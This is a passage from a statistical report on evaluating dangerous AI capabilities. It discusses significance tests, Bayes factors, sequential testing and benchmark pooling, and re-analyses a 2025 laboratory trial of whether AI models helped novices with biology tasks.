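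Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals from the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5 per cent of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95 per cent at every size. The Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but they consider it too wide in practice and recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals instead.

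That recommendation suits general benchmarks better than safety thresholds. Bowyer and colleagues averaged their results over success rates from 0 to 100 per cent, but a developer needs a low error rate for a model at the threshold. A one-sided Wilson bound falls below 5 per cent after 52 clean trials, and a model with a 5 per cent success rate has a 6.9 per cent chance of failing all 52. The exact bound requires 59 clean trials, which keeps that chance below 5 per cent. The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior requires 58, which puts it at 5.1 per cent.

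The Bayesian approach has a clearer advantage when tasks come in related groups. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that let success rates vary between groups gave accurate intervals at all sample sizes.

### Clean results on the steps of a longer task

Some dangerous tasks are so long that models almost never complete them. Evaluators can divide such a task into milestones and, for each one, run the model a few times from a prepared state that precedes it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean result at every milestone implies about the whole task.

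In one example, a model fails ten times at each of four milestones. At 97.5 per cent confidence, these 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8 per cent at every milestone, which would make the chance of passing all four in a row about 0.006 per cent. Forty failures at the complete task would have shown only that the chance of completing it was below 8.8 per cent, so testing the milestones separately seems to provide far stronger evidence.

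The remaining risk depends on whether the model keeps its progress when it fails. Suppose the developer wants to claim that the model has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task even once. If each failure sends the model back to the start, the 40 failures support this claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. A computer-assisted calculation raises this limit to 185. If the model keeps its progress, the failures support the claim for only 10 attempts.

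The number of clean trials needed also grows much faster with the number of attempts covered when failures don't erase progress. For rare risks on a four-milestone task, covering 16 times as many attempts takes about 16 times as many clean trials if failures erase no progress, but only about twice as many if they erase all of it.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. The model must pass every milestone in order, with no alternative route, and its chance of success at each milestone in real use must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this. Their example of how it can fail is a model that, in a small share of campaigns, is in a condition where every attempt succeeds. If that share is 5 per cent, the model completes a two-milestone task in 5 per cent of campaigns, whereas multiplying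 the two success rates gives only 0.25 per cent.

### Ruling out uplift

Comparison studies can use reversed tests too. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. Evaluators can reverse the direction of this test to show that a model gives people little help. The null hypothesis is that the uplift is at least as large as the margin, and they reject it if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the uplift is below the margin.

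An equivalence test checks both that the effect is below the margin and that it is above minus the margin, usually with two one-sided tests (TOST). As Patra and Jha explain, this amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. The interval is 90 per cent because each one-sided test allows a 5 per cent error. A developer usually needs to show only that the effect is below the margin, since a model that makes novices worse at a dangerous task is not a concern.

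With a margin of 5 percentage points, these tests give different results for the two hypothetical studies, even though both have a p-value of 0.20. In the study with 2,000 people in each group, the upper bound on uplift is about 2.4 points, so the evaluators can conclude that any uplift is below the margin. In the study with 20 people in each group, the upper bound is roughly 34 points, so they cannot draw that conclusion.

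Ruling out a small uplift takes many participants. If 10 per cent of people succeed with or without the model, a study needs about 445 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 points, and about 110 in each group to rule out 10 points. The median study that Paskov and colleagues examined had 110 participants in total. With two equal groups, a study of that size would have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an uplift of 14 points, which would raise the success rate from 10 to 24 per cent.

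A statistically significant uplift can also be too small to matter. Patra and Jha imagine a trial of a reading app with 10,000 pupils in each group, where scores rise by 0.03 standard deviations. The gain is significant (p = 0.034), but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 shows it is negligible. Patra and Jha add that an equivalence test does not show that an effect is exactly zero, and that a Bayes factor favouring exactly zero does not by itself show that an effect is within the margin.

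These tests are only as good as the margin, which researchers have to choose before they see the data. Medical researchers have often skipped this step. Of 88 studies from the 1990s that claimed two treatments were equivalent, only 23 per cent had set a margin in advance, according to a review quoted by van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues. The review found that 67 per cent had wrongly based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference.

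### Whether Bayes factors need less data

If both methods can show absence, developers may prefer the one that needs fewer participants. *Decisions about equivalence* (Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues, 2023) compared TOST and two Bayesian methods as ways to show that two groups are practically equivalent. One Bayesian method checks whether the most probable 95 per cent of effect sizes all lie within the margin. The other is a Bayes factor that compares effects inside the margin with effects outside it, like the threshold Bayes factor for success rates.

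In simulations, the Bayes factor detected equivalence more often than the other methods. With margins of about 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, those methods generally needed more than 250 people in each group to be useful. Linde and colleagues therefore recommended the Bayes factor, especially for small studies.

Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, suspected that the Bayes factor did better only because it produced more false positives. A false positive here means declaring two groups equivalent when the true difference is at or beyond the margin. In the original simulations, the usual Bayes factor cutoffs of 3 and 10 both gave false positive rates above 60 per cent when the margin was 0.1.

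Campbell and Gustafson reran the simulations with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, but adjusted the two Bayesian methods to have the same maximum false positive rate as the significance tests. They also added a significance test that is better than TOST for small samples. With TOST, the confidence interval can be wider than the range between the limits, in which case even an observed difference of zero would not give a positive result. The added test checks whether the observed difference is smaller than a true difference at the margin would usually produce, so it gives a positive result whenever the observed difference is close enough to zero.

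When their error rates were set equal, the better significance test and both Bayesian methods had almost identical power in every scenario. The choice of prior made no visible difference, because the adjustment compensated for it. But the Bayes factor needed to keep false positives at 5 per cent ranged from 4.0 to 196.2, depending on the sample size, the margin and the prior. Campbell and Gustafson concluded that it was pointless to argue for either approach on the basis of its performance.

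A reply, *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024), accepts that the Bayes factor had both more power and more false positives in the original comparison. It argues that the adjusted results matter little in practice because researchers use typical cutoffs. That may describe practice fairly, but in capability testing it is a reason to change the cutoffs. With uniform priors on each side of a 5 per cent success rate, eight failures in a row give a Bayes factor above 10 in favour of absence, yet a model with exactly that success rate has a 66 per cent chance of producing them.

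To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the evaluators would need 59 clean trials, which would give a Bayes factor of about 390. A cutoff of 390 for the Bayes factor and a cutoff of 0.05 for the p-value would therefore pass or fail the same clean results. The Bayes factor appears to need fewer trials only because it is held to a more lenient cutoff.

The methods still serve different purposes. Campbell and Gustafson explain that a significance test limits the error rate in the worst case, while a Bayes factor can minimise the average harm from mistakes if true effects vary as the priors describe. The right cutoff for the Bayes factor depends on the prior odds and how bad each kind of mistake is. If the hypotheses are equally likely at the start and passing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as failing a safe one, the cutoff should be 100. A developer that cannot defend its priors has more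 reason to rely on the significance test.

### Stopping early

Dangerous-capability trials can be slow and expensive, so evaluators may want to look at the results as they come in. They can stop early without difficulty if the model has already failed the test. For example, if the plan is to pass a model only after 59 trials without a success, they can stop at the first success.

Extending a test until the model passes raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose the evaluators plan 59 trials, see one success, and extend the test to 93 trials, which allows one success. If they see a second success, they extend it to 124. Each of the three tests on its own would pass a model at the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time. Together they pass it 9.3 per cent of the time, and if the evaluators kept extending the test without limit, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

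An ordinary p-value is valid only if the results did not affect how long the study went on. Patra and Jha simulated comparison studies with no effect, in which researchers checked the results up to 100 times and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. Of these studies, 37.6 per cent produced a false positive. Clinical trials avoid the problem by planning a few interim checks with stricter cutoffs, such as 0.005 halfway through and 0.048 at the end, but this works only if the researchers keep to the plan.

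Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s that lets evaluators check the results after every trial. The evaluators choose a success rate they consider clearly safe, such as 1 per cent, and divide the probability of the results at that rate by their probability at the threshold. They stop and declare the capability absent if the ratio gets high enough, and stop without passing the model if it gets low enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi say this gives the same guarantees as a test of fixed size, with up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

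The saving depends on which fixed test is used for comparison. With a safe rate of 1 per cent, a threshold of 5 per cent and a cutoff of 20, an unbroken run of failures ends the test after 73 trials, 41 per cent fewer than the 124-trial plan that allows two successes. But no method that limits the error to 5 per cent can pass a model after fewer than 59 straight failures, because a model at the threshold has more than a 5 per cent chance of producing a shorter run. The 20 failures in the running example would therefore be too few under any stopping rule.

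Many Bayesians see no need for special rules about when to stop collecting data. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues argue that researchers can continue until the Bayes factor reaches 10 in either direction, and will then be wrong about once for every ten times they are right. Unlike repeated testing with p-values, this does not inevitably lead to the wrong conclusion, because evidence can also build up for the true hypothesis.

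This is correct if the two hypotheses start at even odds and the priors describe the possible effects accurately. Patra and Jha caution that stopping when the Bayes factor looks good can produce too many false positives under some common default priors.

### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis whose average is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. The bound on misleading Bayes factors therefore applies to e-values too. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value that researchers update after every observation has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Patra and Jha compare an e-value to a gambler's money. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that give no advantage if it is true, so a large gain is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

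In a capability test, the evaluators bet against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous. The ratio from the sequential test provides a suitable bet. With a safe rate of 1 per cent and a threshold of 5 per cent, each failure multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. For a model at the threshold, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

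For a model above the threshold, it is less than 1 because successes are more common. The guarantee therefore holds for every dangerous model, not only on average.

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that when the null hypothesis covers many possible values, a Bayes factor is an e-value when averaged over its prior, but not necessarily for each value. With 20 trials and a uniform prior, the Bayes factor for a model with a 5 per cent success rate averages 7.5, far above the limit of 1 for an e-value. The Bayes factor of 2.8 against a rate of exactly 5 per cent is an e-value, because its average is 1 at that threshold and lower for more capable models.

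The factor of 2.8 comes from betting that the model will never succeed. This bet reaches a factor of 20 after 59 failures, the fewest possible, but a single success permanently reduces the factor to zero. A bet on a 1 per cent success rate takes 73 failures to reach 20, and needs about 39 more to recover from a success. Evaluators can also split their stake between the two bets, since an average of valid bets is itself valid, as Polson and colleagues show. With half the stake on each, the combined factor reaches 20 after 64 trials without a success, and a single success no longer reduces it to zero.

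The freedom to stop at any time reduces the test's power. If a model succeeds twice in 124 trials, the fixed test planned for that number passes it, but the bet on a 1 per cent rate has grown only to about 6, so the evaluators would have to continue. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 checks, the e-value method gave false positives in 2.2 per cent of studies, well below the permitted 5 per cent. The ordinary reversed test is more efficient for evaluators who can fix the number of trials in advance and keep to it.

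## A laboratory trial with no significant difference

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published what was then the largest randomised test of whether AI models help novices do complex biology in a physical laboratory. They found no significant difference between novices with AI models and novices with only the internet. The published counts give a Bayes factor of 9.8 in favour of no difference under one set of default priors, but only 1.3 when the alternative hypothesis is a modest uplift.

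### What the participants did

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no protocols or human guidance, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block some dangerous requests.

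The five tasks used low-risk materials to represent stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The primary outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

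### Far fewer successes than planned

The trial's designers assumed that 18.8 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with models. The trial would have had 90 per cent power to detect that difference, but both groups succeeded far less often than assumed.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the power from the internet group's actual success rate, using odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. For example, an increase in the success rate from 10 to 25 per cent is an odds ratio of 3. The trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 per cent power to detect one of 3.

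With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which novices planned a biological attack on paper, some using Reflection's own model, Beam, and others using another company's model, Kimi K3. One person produced about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's combined score, so the comparison depended heavily on which group that person happened to join.

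### The pooled estimate

To get more information from the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. The model estimates an effect for each task, pulls these estimates towards one another, and allows for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

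The team chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing how few people had succeeded. The team tried four versions of the model and chose one by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting. The other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which makes it less likely that the choice of version produced the result.

The pooled estimate is not a Bayes factor. The analysis gives an 85.5 per cent probability that the typical effect is above 1, but this compares helping with hindering, and the continuous prior assigns zero probability to there being exactly no effect.

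### Calculating the default Bayes factor

The Bayes factors below were calculated for this report from the trial's published counts. The simplest one compares two hypotheses about the primary outcome. The first is that both groups have the same success rate, with a uniform prior. The second is that each group has its own success rate, with a separate uniform prior for each.

If the two groups have separate success rates, every count of successes from 0 to 77 is equally probable in the group with models, and every count from 0 to 76 is equally probable in the other group. The probability of exactly four successes in the first group and five in the second is therefore 1/78 × 1/77, or 1 in 6,006.

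If the rate is the same in both groups, every total from 0 to 153 successes is equally probable, so a total of nine has a probability of 1/154. Given nine successes, the probability that exactly four are in the group with models is 25.1 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 1 in 614 for the observed result.

Bayes factor for no difference = 6,006/614 ≈ 9.8

On the usual scale, this Bayes factor is at the top of the "moderate" range, almost "strong". But much of it doesn't come from comparing the two groups. If the rates are separate, all ten ways to divide nine successes between the groups are equally probable, at 10 per cent each. The observed division therefore favours no difference by a factor of only 25.1/10, or 2.5. The remaining factor of 3.9 comes from the low total, which is less probable with separate rates because two rates would have to be low instead of one.

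A trial in which nobody in either group succeeded would give a Bayes factor of 39, which counts as "very strong" evidence of no difference. But it would show only that the task was too hard for novices in eight weeks, with or without a model, and not whether the model would double their odds on an easier task or with more time.

The default factor also changes little with the few successes that matter most. If two more people with models had succeeded, making six successes against five in the other group, the factor would have fallen only from 9.8 to 9.2.

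### Specific amounts of uplift

A more informative calculation takes the nine successes as given and asks how they would divide between the groups, as Fisher's exact test does. If *ψ* is the odds ratio and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*, the probability that four of the nine successes are in the group with models is

C(77, 4) C(76, 5) *ψ*⁴ / Σ C(77, *k*) C(76, 9 − *k*) *ψ*ᵏ

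where the sum runs over *k* from 0 to 9. With no difference (*ψ* = 1), this is 25.1 per cent. With an odds ratio of 3, it is 4.1 per cent. The Bayes factor for no difference against a tripling of the odds is the ratio of these, about 6.1.

Some of the alternatives can come from predictions made before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would succeed without models and 27 per cent with them.

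| Alternative to no difference | Odds ratio | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|
| About the size of the pooled estimate | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Virologists' median forecasts (30% and 40%) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Doubling of the odds | 2 | 2.4 |
| Superforecasters' median forecasts (8% and 16%) | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Median forecasts of the whole panel (12% and 27%) | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| The trial's planning assumption (18.8% and 40.4%) | 2.9 | 5.7 |
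| Tripling of the odds | 3 | 6.1 |

The trial is moderate evidence against the large uplift that its designers and most forecasters expected. It is weak evidence against a doubling of the odds, and almost no evidence against an increase of 40 per cent. The default factor of 9.8 is higher than every factor in the table because its alternative hypothesis includes very large effects in both directions. That hypothesis gives each group's success rate a separate uniform prior, so the average gap between the rates is 33 percentage points, and in half of the cases the model makes novices worse. A developer that quoted only the 9.8 would make the trial seem nearly conclusive.

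These narrower comparisons are also more sensitive to small changes in the results. If there had been six successes against five, the factor against a tripling of the odds would have been 2.7 instead of 6.1.

Unlike the primary outcome, the results of the cell-growing task, one of the three core tasks, suggest that the models helped. Of the people with models, 53 succeeded, compared with 42 of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (p = 0.025). For all 153 participants, the cell results favour a doubling of the odds of success over no difference by about 4 to 1, while the primary outcome favours no difference over a doubling by 2.4 to 1. The cell result should count for somewhat less because it is the most favourable of the five tasks. It also can't simply be combined with the primary outcome, which includes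 success at growing cells. Even so, it is a good reason not to conclude from the trial that the models were no help.

### Ratios and percentage points

The trial looks more conclusive when uplift is measured in percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the primary outcome runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points would rule out an uplift of more than 10 points. METR (2026), which tests AI models and one of whose researchers helped lead this trial, gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The data are hard to reconcile with a 15-point uplift from the models of mid-2025.

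However, a difference in percentage points depends on how hard the task is. When 6.6 per cent of novices succeed unaided, doubling their odds adds just under 6 points. If half of them succeeded unaided, perhaps because they had a year instead of eight weeks, doubling their odds would add 17 points. A developer worried about a patient attacker therefore can't assume that an upper limit of 7 points in this trial would hold outside it.

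### Testing and estimation

Hong and colleagues reported a significance test with a p-value of 0.759 and an estimate that gave an 85.5 per cent probability of a positive effect. A reader could conclude from the first that the models did nothing and from the second that they probably helped. The results differ partly because the test uses one outcome with nine successes, while the estimate uses all five tasks.

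The estimate is the more useful of the two for a decision about safety. Its interval shows that the trial is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling, and readers can compare that interval with their own thresholds. The primary outcome alone gives a success ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Pooling the tasks raised the lower end to 0.74 and happened to leave the upper end at 2.62, so the extra data did more to rule out harm to novices' performance than a large uplift.

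The Bayes factors in the table measure how strongly the data favour no uplift over an uplift of a particular size, which an interval does not. For this trial, the interval and the set of Bayes factors lead to the same conclusion, and either is more informative than the p-value or the default factor alone.

Some developers build a significance test into their definition of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's approach for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under this approach, uplift counts as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. A small study will therefore usually find no material uplift, even if the model helps a great deal.

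Gupta and colleagues applied the rule to attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model, and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A reader would need to know how large an uplift each comparison could have missed to interpret the negative findings for the other three kinds of weapon. A reader would need the same information about an earlier study they describe, in which the RAND Corporation compared 15 teams planning biological attacks and found no significant difference (p = 0.64).

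### A large uplift on the computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues, also from February 2026, found that models helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of difficult problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or by a factor of about three and a half. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval given for it (2.63 to 6.87) is for odds ratios.

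Chance alone does not explain the gap between the two studies well, because the laboratory trial's primary result is about 16 times as likely if there is no difference as it is if the odds ratio is 4.16. The models do not explain the gap well either, because participants in both studies used several of the same ones, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The results most likely differ because the studies measured different abilities. Participants on the computer could succeed by submitting a model's correct answer, while those in the laboratory still had to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something went wrong, and complete three separate tasks. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they often needed to see a technique rather than read about it.

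The laboratory results also show signs of the help that Zhang and colleagues measured. A larger share of people with models than without them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. So the models seem to have helped novices start the tasks and get further, without clearly increasing the number who finished all three.

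Models helped novices on every computer-based problem set except a long virology task. On that task, novices without models scored 58 per cent and those with models scored 53 per cent. All of them had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the benefit of using a model to find information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so its result is less reliable than the others.

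Neither study shows the most that a model could help a skilled user. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone outscored novices using models on most of the computer tasks where the two could be compared. METR similarly notes that the laboratory trial measured participants' ability to use the models as well as the models' capability. For example, 40 per cent of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a failed experiment. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have produced more uplift.

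### Errors that newer models no longer make

Newer models have since superseded all those in the trial. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the seventh of the eight weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last. METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial, and proposes repeating such trials about twice a year.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a specific reason to expect a different result from newer models. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with access to models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped the rest.

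The notebooks suggested otherwise, since many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

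Sixty people with models got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had put all of them on the right path, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. Only 14 people completed it with just the internet, so the difference would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. This calculation is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. But it shows that better advice could have changed the result for this task without any improvement in the participants' practical skills.

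Other evidence also suggests that newer models might help more. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent gains on biology tests are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. The Bayes factors for the laboratory trial concern only the models its participants used, so a developer could not apply them to a later model without evidence that its capabilities were similar.

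After learning the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of novices with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts without the evidence from the notebooks, which suggests that model errors, as well as a lack of practical skill, held the novices back.

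## Combining results from many benchmarks

Developers usually test a model on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. If several benchmarks test the same capability, evaluators have to combine the results into one conclusion. If each tests a different capability, they have to work out how far they can trust many conclusions at once.

### Multiplying Bayes factors

Suppose the evaluators spread their 20 trials over ten benchmarks for one capability, with two trials on each, and the model fails them all. With a uniform prior, the two failures on each benchmark give a Bayes factor of 3 for absence. Multiplying the ten factors gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but 20 failures on a single benchmark gave only 21.

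Evaluators can multiply Bayes factors from different benchmarks only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that for a given success rate, failing one benchmark does not make failing another more likely. They must also calculate each new factor using the prior over success rates as updated by the earlier results.

The product of 59,049 violates the second condition because it uses the same prior for every benchmark. The 121 from splitting the 20 failures into two batches had the same error. If the prior is updated after each benchmark, the tenth benchmark contributes a factor of only 1.1, and the ten factors multiply to 21.

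Reusing the original prior can also understate the evidence. *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) re-analysed two experiments on whether apes anticipate where a person with a false belief will look for something. In the first, 20 of 30 apes looked at the expected place first, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.15 against random looking. In the second, 17 of 22 did so, which gives 6.9 with the original uniform prior but 16.4 with the prior updated on the first experiment. The correct combined Bayes factor is therefore 1.15 × 16.4, or about 19, whereas reusing the uniform prior gives about 8. The figure of 19 still assumes that the experiments are independent, which is doubtful because nearly all the apes in the second had also taken part in the first.

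The figure of 59,049 would be correct if the danger hypothesis instead gave a dangerous model ten unrelated success rates, one for each benchmark. *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials* (2024) combines repeated studies in this way, giving each its own effect and multiplying the marginal likelihoods. This approach is hard to defend when the studies or benchmarks are supposed to measure the same thing. Datta and colleagues warn that multiplying Bayes factors from independent studies is not generally valid without further assumptions, and cite work showing that it can mislead.

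| Danger hypothesis | Bayes factor for *p* = 0 after two failures on each of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Success rate of exactly 5% on every benchmark | 2.8 |
| Related but different rates | 16 |
| One unknown rate for all benchmarks, uniform prior | 21 |
| Ten unrelated rates, each with a uniform prior | 59,049 |

Updating the prior does not correct for a violation of the first condition. Benchmarks often share question sources, and evaluators often use the same prompts for all of them, so one flaw could make a capable model fail all ten.

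Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, rank models using 50 questions from seven benchmarks. They assume that a model's answers are independent at each level of ability, so they multiply the probabilities of those answers. Their results give some reason to doubt this assumption. OpenAI's o1 outperformed DeepSeek-R1 mainly in fields that require a lot of knowledge, which suggests that a model's answers within a field tend to be right or wrong together. If so, the method overstates the certainty of each model's rank.

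### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical statistical model treats an AI model's success rates on different benchmarks as related but not identical. It assumes that the rates come from a common distribution and estimates the rates and the distribution together. A low score on one benchmark then lowers the estimates for the others but does not determine them.

The factor of 16 in the table comes from a simple version. A dangerous model's average success rate has a uniform prior, and its rates on individual benchmarks vary around that average, so that two trials on the same benchmark have a correlation of 0.5. If *q* is the average failure rate, the probability of failing both trials on one benchmark is *q*(1 + *q*)/2. The marginal likelihood of failing all 20 is

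∫₀¹ [*q*(1 + *q*)/2]¹⁰ d*q* ≈ 0.063

and the Bayes factor is 1/0.063, or about 16. If all 20 failures had come from one benchmark, the same assumptions would give a factor of only about 4, because a capable model might happen to be bad at that benchmark.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar advantage in real data. They fitted a hierarchical model to 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks for AI agents. It separates a model's general ability from its particular strengths on some benchmarks, on some tasks and with some scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions). With *B* benchmarks and *N* tasks in total, the error in comparing models' general ability has the form

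error variance = scaffold part + benchmark part/*B* + task part/*N*

Adding tasks reduces only the last part. Hardy and colleagues measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, from 0 to 1. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised a benchmark's reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

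The general-ability estimates also matched the rankings on four other benchmarks more closely than plain average scores did, although three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models. These results concern the ranking of models, but a threshold applies to their scores, which Hardy and colleagues found to be substantially less reliable.

A hierarchical model needs information about how much success rates vary, and a clean result provides none. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimate the distribution of success rates across questions from one AI system's own results. With five trials per science question, they predicted measures of repeated success over 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a simpler method. But if the system failed every trial, the best-fitting distribution would put every success rate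 at zero. Evaluators would then have to use results from other models that sometimes succeed to estimate how rates vary, or choose a prior.

Ignoring the structure of the data may lead evaluators to infer differences between models that do not exist, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. It can also hide real differences. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which two models differ but one of the three tasks has very few questions. The usual interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to +1.0 percentage points, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the models perform equally well.

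NIST, the US standards institute, found that hierarchical models, when well specified, estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, but they relied on more assumptions.

Pooling is also risky if the benchmarks measure different capabilities. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 trials, or 10 per cent, on a cyberattack benchmark. If the evaluators expected a rate of 2 per cent based on its results on unrelated benchmarks, and gave that expectation as much weight as 50 trials, the pooled estimate would fall to 4.3 per cent, below the 5 per cent threshold.

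### Claims about several capabilities at once

A developer that wants to release a model usually needs to show that it has none of the dangerous capabilities on a list. This claim is false if the model has even one of them. Suppose the list has ten capabilities and the developer is 95 per cent sure that the model lacks each one. If these ten judgements are independent, the probability that the model lacks all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that it lacks all ten, the developer would need to be about 99.5 per cent sure for each.

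Capabilities are rarely independent, since a model that is good at one kind of scientific work is often good at others. The probability that all ten claims are true would be 95 per cent if they were always true or false together, and 50 per cent if no two of them could be false at once.

An average score across capabilities cannot show that a model lacks every one of them, because it can hide a single bad result. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, calculate probabilities for the worst case directly. For a set of 100 harmful requests, for example, they estimate the refusal rate on the request the model is least likely to refuse. They treat the requests as independent, which they call a practical starting point.

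### Corrections that make "no effect" easier to find

Researchers who run many significance tests face a related problem, called multiplicity. If a model gives no uplift on any of ten independent tasks, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one result will be significant. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.5 per cent.

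The correction reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A large study with 80 per cent power in a single one-sided test would have only 46 per cent power at the stricter significance level. A developer running a safety test for uplift could therefore make a finding of "no significant effect" more likely just by measuring more outcomes.

A dispute of this kind arose over OpenAI's study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five research tasks, each covering one stage of making a biological threat. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers.

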